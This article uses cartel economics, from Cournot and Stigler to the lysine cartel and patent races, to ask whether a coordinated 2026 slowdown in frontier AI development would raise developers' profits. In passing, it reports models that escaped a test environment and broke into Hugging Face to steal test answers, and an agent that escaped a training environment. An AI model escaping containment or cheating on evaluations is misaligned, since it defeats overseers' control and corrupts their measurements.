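# Would slowing AI development together raise the developers' profits, as output cartels do?

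## How do output cartels make restraint pay?

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit price competition, output or another form of rivalry. Members of an output cartel agree to sell less than they otherwise would, so that buyers bid up the price. Selling less together raises their profits, which is one reason some cartels last for years even where no court will enforce their terms.

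In September 2026 the heads of leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies publicly backed a joint slowdown in developing the most advanced AI systems, and subscribers sued them for it. The economics of ordinary cartels is a starting point for judging whether such a slowdown would raise the companies' profits, as cutting output raises a cartel's.

### Why competing firms overproduce

Suppose four firms make the same good, and each unit costs 10 to make. The price is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total number of units they sell. If Q is 40, the price is 60, and each further unit lowers it by 1 for all four firms.

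Suppose each firm picks its own output and takes the output of the others as given. A firm that makes q units and adds one more earns P − 10 on the new unit but loses about q, because the price of its other units drops by 1. It stops expanding when the gain equals the loss, at P − 10 = q. With four identical firms, Q is 4q, so 90 − 4q = q, and each firm makes 18 units. Total output is 72, the price is 28, and each firm earns 18 on each of its 18 units, or 324 in total.

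When one firm adds a unit, the price also drops on the 54 units that its rivals sell, but the firm's calculation leaves out that loss. A single owner of all four firms would count it and stop at P − 10 = Q, selling 45 units in total at a price of 55. Cutting output by three eighths would thus raise joint profit, the summed profit of all parties to an agreement, by more than half, from 1,296 under competition to 2,025 (506 for each firm).

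Economists call this kind of rivalry Cournot competition, after the French mathematician Augustin Cournot. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), he considered two owners of identical springs who supply one market, and showed that each, acting alone, sells more than is best for the pair. He also showed that the price keeps falling as the number of producers grows. With more firms, each bears a smaller share of the revenue lost when its extra output lowers the price. In the example here, the price would be 55 with one firm, 40 with two, 28 with four and about 18 with ten, and it would approach the unit cost of 10 as more firms entered.

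Cournot also argued that the two owners would not simply keep to the output that suits them both, because either could gain for a while by moving away from it. The other would then respond, and each response would take the pair further from their best position, which therefore "can only be maintained by means of a formal engagement".

### Joint profit and the temptation to defect

If the four firms make such an agreement at 11.25 units each and one secretly produces one more unit, the price falls from 55 to 54. That firm makes a profit of 44 on the extra unit and loses 11.25 on its other units, so it gains 32.75. The other three firms lose 33.75 between them, so the group's total profit falls by 1.

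The firm can go beyond one unit. If it defects, meaning it breaks the agreement while the other parties keep it, it profits most by making about 28 units.

| | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 18 | 28 | 324 | 1,296 |
| Cartel | 11.25 | 55 | 506 | 2,025 |
| One firm defects | 28.1 (defector), 11.25 (each other firm) | 38 | 791 (defector), 316 (each other firm) | 1,740 |

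The three loyal firms end up with 316 each, slightly less than they would have earned had nobody agreed to anything.

In this example, the agreement raises the four firms' joint profit, but each firm would still gain by defecting. If the firms cut their total output below 18 units, their joint profit would fall below the 1,296 they earn under open competition, even if every firm complied. Compliance is therefore not proof that an agreement raises joint profit, and members may defect even from one that does.

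The claim that a profitable agreement is "self-reinforcing" is right in one sense. Each member earns 182 more per round in the cartel than under competition, which gives it a reason to join, to stay, and to spend money on watching the others. If the firms expect to meet again, each also risks losing that extra profit by cheating. A defector gains 285 in the round in which it cheats. If the others then return to competition for good, it earns 182 less in every later round than it would have in the cartel, and it is behind after two such rounds.

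The cartel's profit does not remove the temptation to cheat, because both come from the gap between price and cost. Members who keep to the agreement profit from that gap, and a member that cheats also earns it on every extra unit it sells.

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler assumed that the few sellers in a concentrated market want to collude, because their combined profit is highest when they act as one monopolist. He also took it as established that a member who can secretly break the agreement earns more than one who keeps to it. Whether a cartel works therefore depends on whether its members can detect cheating. Once they detect a price cut, they will match it, and the cheat will have gained little.

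Cheating is hard to detect because cheats deny it and customers lie about the offers they have received. According to Stigler, the best evidence is that one seller is winning business it would not otherwise get. But customers also change suppliers for other reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a game of dice. A player who would lose 15 rounds out of 50 by chance may just be unlucky to lose 20, but will conclude that the die is loaded after losing 400 out of 1,000.

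Stigler calculated how much business a seller could gain by secretly cutting its price before its rivals had grounds for suspicion. In his example, there are ten sellers and a hundred buyers, and each buyer has a 90 per cent chance of returning to the usual supplier. The price-cutter could take customers worth about 5 per cent of its normal sales from any one rival, and about 50 per cent from all nine. If the nine rivals pool their records, the total drops to about 29 per cent. The scope for cheating shrinks as each seller has more customers, and grows as more new buyers enter the market.

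A cartel that polices badly can still survive by requiring less restraint from its members. Suppose the four firms in the example agreed to produce 15 units each instead of 11.25. The price would be 40 and each firm would earn 450, which is 56 below the full cartel profit. But the gain from defecting would fall from 285 to 56. Stigler expected weakly policed cartels to behave roughly this way and to set prices not much above the competitive level.

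His preferred remedy was to fix market shares. If each of the four firms is certain to keep exactly a quarter of sales, one firm can add a unit only when all four do, and the price then drops by 4 instead of 1. A firm that cheats by adding a unit to its 11.25 therefore lowers its own profit from 506 to 502.

All of this assumes that the members know what they are agreeing to. Stigler thought his theory would extend from prices to other kinds of rivalry if a definite policy maximises joint profit and rivals can see one another's moves. He gave lobbying for a favourable law as an example of a clear common aim, and "directions of research" as an example of a vague one.

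### The lysine cartel

An unusually well documented output cartel sold lysine, an amino acid that farmers feed to chickens and pigs to make them grow. Its members spent about two years learning what Stigler had worked out in theory, and an informant taped many of their conversations for the FBI. Judge Kanne (2000) set out the facts in *United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson*, the federal appeals court decision that upheld the convictions of two of the executives.

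Until 1991, three Japanese and Korean companies made all the world's lysine. They sometimes fixed prices, at up to $3.00 a pound. Then the American company Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) opened a plant designed to be the largest in the world, and a second Korean producer entered the market. The price war that followed cut the price to about 70 cents a pound.

In June 1992, ADM met two of the Asian producers in Mexico City. They easily agreed on higher prices but could not agree on how much each should sell. ADM wanted a third of the market, which Ajinomoto, the Japanese company that had long led the industry, thought was far too much. The group raised prices anyway, to $1.05. By the spring of 1993 the price was falling again, because each company had a reason to underbid the agreed price and the others had to match it or lose the sale.

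The producers repaired their agreement in the autumn. Michael Andreas, ADM's vice chairman, threatened to flood the market unless they agreed on volumes, then accepted less than a third of sales for ADM in return for a large part of the market's future growth. For 1994 the companies expected to sell 245,000 tons worldwide. They assigned 84,000 to Ajinomoto, 67,000 to ADM, and 46,000, 34,000 and 14,000 to the three smaller producers. The smallest held out until March and got 17,000. Every month each producer telephoned its sales figures to a manager at Ajinomoto. Any company that sold more than its allotment was to make up the difference by buying lysine from those that had sold less.

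That last clause did the most to discourage undercutting, because a company with a guaranteed quantity gains nothing by lowering its price. The Ajinomoto manager later testified that under such a deal "lowering the price is very silly". The new American price of $1.20 held through the first months of 1994, and by the end of the year each company had sold close to its allotted volume.

It is less certain how much the members gained. Connor (1997), in *The Global Lysine Price-Fixing Conspiracy of 1992–1995*, estimated that buyers were overcharged by at least $70 million. Some of the rise in price had other causes. Kanne noted that a strong commodities market in the summer of 1993 let the producers raise prices several times while they still had no agreement on volumes. Shareholders eventually bore more than $200 million in penalties, damages and legal costs, by Connor's count.

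FBI raids, not cheating, ended the lysine cartel. By then it was under strain from bargaining, because one of the Korean producers had demanded a larger share for 1995 and the others had excluded it from the volume agreement. Many other cartels have also ended for reasons other than cheating. James Griffin (2000), a senior antitrust official at the US Justice Department, told lawyers that the lysine producers' methods were common among the international cartels his division had recently uncovered.

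Later evidence also qualifies Stigler's emphasis on cheating. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, surveyed many studies and found that entry by new producers and quarrels over terms ended more cartels than cheating did. Cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades. The samples lean toward cartels that prosecutors caught or that left good records, so nobody knows how well they represent the rest.

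*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a later statistical study, supports the lysine producers' choice of method. Cartels with a compensation scheme were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. This suggests that a cartel is already in trouble by the time it punishes its members. Fear of retaliation could still keep members honest, since a cartel whose threat works does not need to retaliate.

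### Where cutting output pays

In the example, joint profit rose because the price went from 28 to 55 and buyers still took 45 units. That depends on buyers having no good substitute. If another product did the same job and was available in any quantity at 30, the cartel could charge no more than 30. It would do best to sell 70 units, for a joint profit of 1,400, and its gain over competition would shrink from 729 to 104. Lysine producers faced such a ceiling because feed makers could switch to soy or fish meal, and the price of those substitutes was one of the two main influences on what the producers could charge.

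The members must also hold most of the industry's capacity, or outsiders will replace the output they withhold. The old Asian lysine cartel had the whole market until two newcomers built plants. *Gains to producers from the cartelization of exhaustible resources* compared the best price path for a cartel with the competitive one for three groups of exporting countries. It found gains from a cartel in oil and in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but not in copper. A main reason was that the copper group had a smaller share of its market.

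Finally, a cartel benefits if its members can sell later what they do not sell now. An oil producer that pumps less this year still owns the oil, so part of the revenue it gives up is only postponed, whereas a seller whose product spoils or goes out of date loses the sale for good. Cutting output can still be profitable without later sales, as it is in the example, where the firms never sell the 27 missing units.

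The same feature can also limit the gain, because the postponed units come back to the market. In *Monopoly and the Rate of Extraction of Exhaustible Resources*, the economist Joseph Stiglitz considered a fixed stock of oil divided between two periods, with buyers consuming in the second whatever they did not consume in the first. He found that a monopolist's prices are in some cases identical to those of competing sellers. If the four firms had a stock of 60 units to sell over two similar years, and could earn no interest by selling early, they would sell 30 a year at a price of 70 whether they competed or colluded. Holding back units in the first year would leave more to sell in the second, which would lower that year's price.

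## What would AI developers slow down, and how does that differ from cutting output?

The lysine producers sold less lysine. A frontier developer, a company that trains some of the most capable AI models, could slow down by doing less research and training, by delaying the release of a finished model, or by selling less use of the models already on the market and charging more for it. Only the last is the kind of output cut that raises a cartel's profits.

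### Research, release and sales

Suppose each of the four firms in the earlier example also spends 200 per round on research. It earns 324 from sales, so it keeps 124.

If every firm cuts its research by a quarter, each saves 50 in that round. Buyers get the same product at the same price, so profit rises to 174. Buyers are harmed later, when the product is worse than it would have been.

Now suppose the research is complete, and each firm has a better version ready that buyers would pay 10 more per unit for. If all four release it, each sells 20 units at a price of 30 and keeps 200. If all four hold it back, each still sells 18 units of the old version at 28 and keeps 124. They have already spent the research money, so waiting saves them nothing, and each firm gives up 76 per round.

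If the firms instead cut output to the cartel level of 11.25 units each, the price jumps to 55 and each keeps 306.

| In the first round | Units per firm | Price | Profit from sales | Research cost | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint, old version | 18 | 28 | 324 | 200 | 124 |
| Less research | 18 | 28 | 324 | 150 | 174 |
| Better version released | 20 | 30 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
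| Better version held back | 18 | 28 | 324 | 200 | 124 |
| Output cut | 11.25 | 55 | 506 | 200 | 306 |

Cutting output raises the price of products buyers can already get, whereas doing less research and delaying releases limits the quality of future products without restricting current sales. In AI, a slowdown might even increase current sales, because developers can use many of the same chips for training and for inference (running a trained model to answer users). A company that trains less has more chips to serve customers, which would tend to lower prices.

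The restraints also differ in how much a firm needs its rivals to join in. If one firm cut its output to 11.25 units while the other three kept selling 18, its earnings from sales would immediately fall from 324 to 278. A firm that cut research while its rivals continued theirs would immediately save the 50 it spends on research, and would suffer only when its rivals' products became better than its own.

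Two episodes in the summer of 2026 resembled a halt in sales and a delayed release, although the US government imposed both. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

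Buyers still lose something when a better model comes late. In an agreed slowdown, frontier developers would agree to improve or release models more slowly than each would alone. This would limit their competition on quality, so it fits the broad definition of a cartel. But if it raised their joint profit, the gain would not come from a shortage like the one the lysine producers created.

### What the companies proposed in 2026

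On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The call appeared in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. They wrote that AI had not reached that point but could do so sooner than most institutions were ready for. In May, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase.

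Favaro and Clark expected that Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if the other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. No such system existed, so the offer did not yet bind Anthropic to do anything. Favaro and Clark also saw that a company could easily hide a training run and take the lead by quietly carrying on, the same kind of problem that Stigler had described in price cartels. They thought a pause by a single company would change which company was in front and achieve little else.

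Employees of the leading companies followed on 28 July with a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its more than 1,200 signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

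The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would require, but they did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

Axios described the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each company does better by carrying on. The four firms in the output example are in one too. Those firms would raise their profits by holding back together, whereas the AI companies in Axios' account would gain safety, and their profits might rise or fall.

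Amodei (2026) made a more definite proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, he said, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The attack on Hugging Face had also persuaded him that a more capable swarm of AI agents could do catastrophic damage. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

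He set out three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.
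- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Three rivals replied in public the same day. The whole exchange took nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI division, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also promised that OpenAI would bring in independent evaluators (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). That was the only concrete commitment in the three replies, and it concerned inspection rather than speed. Subscribers sued over this public show of support.

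OpenAI also slowed down by itself that month, pausing the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

On 30 November Anthropic announced its own delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would bind all frontier developers and include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also listed steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused model launches, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in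 new essay*. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", a less favorable view of pausing than Favaro and Clark had taken in June.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the pretraining delay did not affect the models Anthropic already sold. The delay may not have saved much money either, because Anthropic still pays the more than 100 technical employees it moved from the teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. In the four-firm example, cutting research raised profit at once, but a developer that moves its researchers to safety work gets little of that saving.

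OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, asked for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits and could pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. Pachocki had proposed the same measure a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

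Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Such a limit would cap a model's capability but let each company sell as much use of it as buyers wanted. Companies at the same limit could still undercut one another's prices.

| Step | What it slows | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
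| Anthropic's offer to pause (June) | Research and training | Anthropic, but only if other leading developers verifiably do the same |
| Outside evaluators (September) | Nothing directly | Each company alone |
| Limits on the rate of progress (September) | Research and training | Developers in democratic countries together, with government help |
| OpenAI's pause (September) | Training and testing | OpenAI alone |
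| Pretraining delay and 14-day wait (November) | Research and training | Anthropic alone |
| Pause in model launches (November) | Release | Anthropic alone |
| Capability limits (November) | Training of models beyond the limit | All leading developers together |

None of these steps would cap sales of existing models or raise their price. The only restraints companies have carried out are ones they adopted alone, and the steps that need agreement are still proposals.

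They are also mild compared with what some people want. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought Amodei's November essay was a step in the right direction but didn't go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international deal. We can learn little from a six-week delay about how a slowdown that long would affect the companies' profits.

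### Motive and profit

Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead in AI. This is a claim about relative position, which each developer would keep if all slowed by the same amount, even if they all earned less.

In November he went further and wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue, or a large part of its commercial lead, for its mission. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes does not, and at other times has little choice.

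Amodei described a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract talented staff, and sometimes customers, so rivals copy them. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. On this account, some kinds of caution benefit a company commercially even if it acts alone.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, however, Dave Karpf (2026), who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, called the September essay's plan a series of proposals "that all benefit Anthropic", the company he judged to be winning the AI race. He believed Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it came second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic went public in November, less than two weeks before Amodei announced the training delay.

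Karpf mainly objected to self-regulation. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf answered that bank supervisors have an effect because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also objected that Amodei wants the government to make everyone do the testing that Anthropic already does, which would give Anthropic an advantage over its competitors. This gain differs from a cartel's, because a rule that costs rivals more than it costs the leader can make the leader richer while the industry's joint profit falls.

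David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, suspected that the companies were seeking "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that served their own interests. Berkowitz reported that Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government and said that a refusal would prove his point. By that test, Anthropic's delay in November counts in its favour, because it did not wait for a law or for its rivals.

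Other critics were responding to earlier Anthropic statements and policies. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the company was making "a genuine call to slow down", but he was talking about the June essay, published three months before Amodei's plan. In a June post reproduced in Willison (2026), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard attacked Anthropic for using its best model for frontier AI research while promising to sabotage others who tried to do the same. He wanted the leading company barred from such use and everyone else allowed it, and he said he did not favour slowing AI's self-improvement at all. The policy analyst Dean Ball was attacking the same June policy when he accused Anthropic of anticompetitive conduct. A company may well gain at its rivals' expense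 by denying them the use of its best model, but that is different from a plan for all of them to slow down.

Knowing why developers slowed down together would not settle whether their profits would rise. Slowing down might save their companies a lot of money on training, even if the executives cared only about safety. It might also reduce revenue, even if they hoped to profit, because customers may have been paying for the improvements they stopped making. Members of an ordinary cartel can also misjudge the effect on profit, by cutting output so far that they earn less than they would under competition.

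The sacrifices that Amodei and Altman describe are also weak evidence about an agreed slowdown, because their companies made them alone. When one developer stops training for six weeks, its rivals can use the time to catch up or pull ahead, which is presumably most of what OpenAI meant by a competitive cost. If all the developers stopped for the same six weeks, that disadvantage would largely disappear. They might still all lose money if customers spent less on AI because models were improving more slowly.

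## How could slower development raise joint profits?

If all frontier developers slowed down together, they would spend less on research but lose some revenue, because customers would pay less for older models than for the better ones that research would have produced. Joint profit would rise if the savings exceeded the lost revenue. This is possible because part of what each developer earns from research is revenue taken from other developers, which economists call business stealing. The group as a whole does not lose that revenue when all its members slow down.

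### Research that takes customers from rivals

In an example with invented numbers, four developers together spend X billion dollars a year on research. Industry revenue is 20 × √(X/10) billion dollars, so quadrupling research spending doubles revenue. Each developer's share of the revenue equals its share of the research spending.

Each developer raises its spending until one more dollar brings in only one more dollar of revenue. Four equal developers reach this point when they spend a total of $30.6 billion. Their combined revenue is then $35 billion, which leaves a joint profit of $4.4 billion.

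At that point, another dollar of research by one developer adds a dollar to its own revenue but only 57 cents to the industry's. The other 43 cents come from its rivals. A single owner of all four developers would stop at a total of $10 billion, where another dollar of research adds exactly a dollar to industry revenue. Revenue would be $20 billion and joint profit $10 billion.

| Total research ($bn) | Industry revenue ($bn) | Joint profit ($bn) |
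|---|---|---|
| 30.6 (competition) | 35.0 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 10 (highest joint profit) | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

The developers earn more profit at any total between 0.6 and 30.6 billion than they do under competition. A pace chosen purely for safety could therefore raise their profits, even if another pace would raise them more.

Unlike the output cartel in the earlier example, the developers take in 43 per cent less revenue than under competition. Their joint profit rises only because research spending falls by 67 per cent.

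Share prices give some evidence that a new model takes expected profit from rival developers. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models and cost about as much to use. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that over the next two days shares in two smaller Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell by 35 and 17 per cent. Futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5 and 2 per cent. Investors were also reacting to a fall in chip stocks and to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, so Taboga did not attribute the losses to Kimi K3 alone.

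### Races for a prize

The theory of patent races gives the same result when only one firm can win. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) considered identical firms competing to make one invention. The first to succeed earns a fixed income from it forever, and the others get nothing. A firm that spends more is likely to succeed sooner.

Suppose each of four firms works at a pace that would produce the invention in four years on average. The first firm to succeed will then do so after 12 months on average, and each has a 25 per cent chance of being first. If one firm doubles its pace, its chance rises to 40 per cent, entirely at the expense of its three rivals, whose chances each fall to 20 per cent. The group gains only because the first success comes sooner, after 9.6 months on average instead of 12.

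In Loury's formula, a firm that spends x expects a profit of

V × h / (r × (a + h + r)) − x

where V is the yearly income from the invention, r is the interest rate, h is the firm's own rate of success and a is the combined rate of its rivals. When one firm does more research, it raises a for every other firm and so lowers their expected profit. It has no reason to count that loss. Loury concluded that each firm spends more than is socially optimal. He set aside any difference between the public's gain from the invention and the firms' own, so in his model the socially optimal amount is also the one with the highest joint profit.

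In Loury's model, firms pay for all their research at the start, and each firm spends less when it has more rivals. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980), each firm instead pays a fixed sum at the start and then a running cost until one of them wins. Each firm then spends more when it has more rivals, because the race is likely to end sooner and the firm expects to pay the running cost for less time. In both models, each firm does more research than is best for the firms as a group.

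An AI developer that comes second can still sell its models. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps buy access to models from many companies, and found that four popular apps each used a mix of models. Business stealing is therefore likely to be weaker in AI than in a patent race, where the losers get nothing.

Gan (2026) adapted the race to three AI companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In this version, a company improves its odds of winning a commercial prize by being the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. A one-year lead over any one rival multiplies the company's odds against that rival by 2.5. Fast development also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three companies.

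Gan asked how much another month of delay would have to reduce the danger before the companies accepted it. Acting together, the three companies would require a reduction of 0.25 points on Gan's scale of accumulated danger. A company racing against the others would require 8.3 points. Business stealing accounts for 7.5 of those points, and another 0.5 arises because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates.

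In Gan's baseline, racing companies reach the goal in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. At the pace that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and face a 6 per cent chance. On those numbers, slowing down more than triples the companies' expected joint payoff, entirely because they are more likely to survive. The extra 51 months alone would reduce it by about 12 per cent.

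Gan left out revenue from customers and any saving on research, so these figures concern a different source of profit from the one in the four-developer example. Business stealing also plays a large role partly because Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half of their computing power into research. Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk if this is the first change made, but only 39 per cent if the companies already take into account the full danger of their own research.

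### Selling each model for longer

A developer pays for a model before releasing it and earns the money back while the model is on sale. The research group Epoch AI warned in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that rivals may force a developer to replace a model before recovering its cost. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5 within three months. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably not been on sale long enough to pay for its development.

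Suppose a model costs 6 to develop and earns 1 a month until a better one replaces it. A developer that must replace its model every four months develops nine models in three years, spends 54 and earns 36, for a loss of 18. If all the developers agree to leave nine months between models, each develops four, spends 24 and still earns 36, for a profit of 12.

That calculation assumes customers would spend just as much on the older models. The five extra models cost 30, so they would have been worth developing if they had raised the group's revenue by more than 30.

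A slowdown also lengthens the time a model can earn money only if newer models from the same group of companies are what cuts that time short. According to the Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?*, the cost of GPT-4-class capability fell by about 90 per cent in its first 16 months on the market. Developers could keep cutting inference costs during a slowdown, and customers would expect prices to fall too. Some customers would also turn to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that these cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of the same intelligence.

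### Replacing one's own product

A new model can also take customers from the developer's own older model. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, showed why this weakens a monopolist's incentive to invent. Suppose a monopolist earns 12 a year from its existing product and would earn 15 from a new one that made the old one worthless. It would gain only 3 a year by inventing, while an inventor with no existing product would gain the full 15. If developing the product cost the equivalent of 10 a year, only the newcomer would develop it.

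Arrow measured a monopolist's incentive to invent a cost-saving method as its profit after the invention minus its profit before it. He proved that this is always smaller than what an outside inventor could earn by licensing the same method to a competitive industry. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent. Today, if a frontier developer does not make its own models obsolete, a rival will. Cozzi (2007), in *The Arrow Effect under Competitive R&D*, argued that an incumbent in such a market knows its own research will not change how soon its product becomes obsolete. It therefore has no reason to hold back its research to protect that product.

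An agreed slowdown would partly restore Arrow's condition. If no party is about to release a better model, the profit on existing models is safer, and the group can count the loss of that profit as a cost of each new release.

Anthropic's release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 seems to have replaced sales of its own older model. Fradkin found that use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell as customers took up the new version, while use of comparable models from other companies did not obviously change. Both versions cost $3 per million input tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, so customers who switched did not pay more per token. But without the new release, Anthropic might have lost those customers to rivals.

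By contrast, use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, grew quickly without a matching fall in use of any model Fradkin compared it with, which suggests that it brought new business to the market. Developers would lose that kind of revenue by slowing down together. Fradkin's data cover three months on one marketplace, which has many programmers among its users, and exclude sales through companies' own apps, so they cannot show which pattern is more common.

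### How fast revenue grows with research

The benefit of research to the developers as a group depends on how much it adds to their combined revenue. If a new model only takes customers from a rival or from its developer's own older model, the industry has paid for research and gained no revenue.

In the four-developer example, each developer earns R/X for every dollar it spends on research, where R is industry revenue and X is total research spending. If one developer spends more and R grows by a smaller percentage than X, R/X falls and its rivals earn less. The developer ignores their loss, so it keeps spending even after an extra dollar of research adds less than a dollar to industry revenue. At that point, the developers can raise their joint profits by slowing down together.

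If R grows by a larger percentage than X, R/X rises and the rivals earn more. The developer ignores that benefit too, so it does less research than would be best for the group, and the group gains by speeding up.

The size of the effect follows from the same reasoning. Let e be the percentage by which industry revenue grows when total research grows by 1 per cent. With n equal developers, another dollar of research earns

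- (R/X) × (1 + (e − 1)/n) for the developer that spends it
- (R/X) × e for the group.

The developer's return exceeds the group's by (R/X) × (1 − e) × (1 − 1/n). This difference is positive when e is below 1 and negative when e is above 1. In the example, e is 0.5 and the difference is the 43 cents taken from rivals.

The gain from slowing shrinks quickly as e approaches 1. If e were 0.9 and the four developers still spent 30.6 billion under competition, the best possible agreement would raise joint profit by only about 0.7 billion, compared with 5.6 billion in the original example.

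When e is above 1, each developer wants to keep expanding until it runs out of money or chips. Suppose revenue is 20 × (X/10)^1.5 and the available chips limit total research to 20 billion. The developers then earn 56.6 billion in revenue and 36.6 billion in joint profit. If they agreed to cut research to 15 billion, their joint profit would fall to 21.7 billion.

A shortage of chips or money also matters when e is below 1. The rule that the group gains by slowing assumes each developer does as much research as it wants. If the shortage had held the original four developers to a total of 8 billion, they would already be below the most profitable level, and any further cut would reduce their joint profit.

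Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that lose profit by slowing down together, even though each firm's progress takes business from the other. In their formula, a step forward might raise a firm's own profit by 35 per cent and lower its rival's by 18 per cent. If both took the step, each would earn about 11 per cent more. Development is free up to a maximum speed, so slowing down saves no money. The firms' only reason to slow down is that moving too far ahead of safety research exposes both to a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium.

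### When research leaks to rivals

Research can also help rivals directly, because they may copy its results without paying. Economists call this a spillover, and it can reverse an agreement's effect on research.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, considered two firms that first choose how much research to do and then compete on output as Cournot's do. If a firm's research lowers its own cost per unit by x, it also lowers its rival's by βx, where β is the fraction that leaks.

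The firm's research lowers its own cost, which lets it expand and take sales from the rival, but part of the cost reduction leaks and lowers the rival's cost too. In the model, the change in the rival's output is proportional to 2β − 1, where β is the share of the cost reduction that leaks, so the rival loses if less than half leaks and gains if more than half does.

When the two firms choose their research jointly but still compete on output, they take these effects into account. They do less research than they would separately if β is below 0.5, and more if it is above 0.5.

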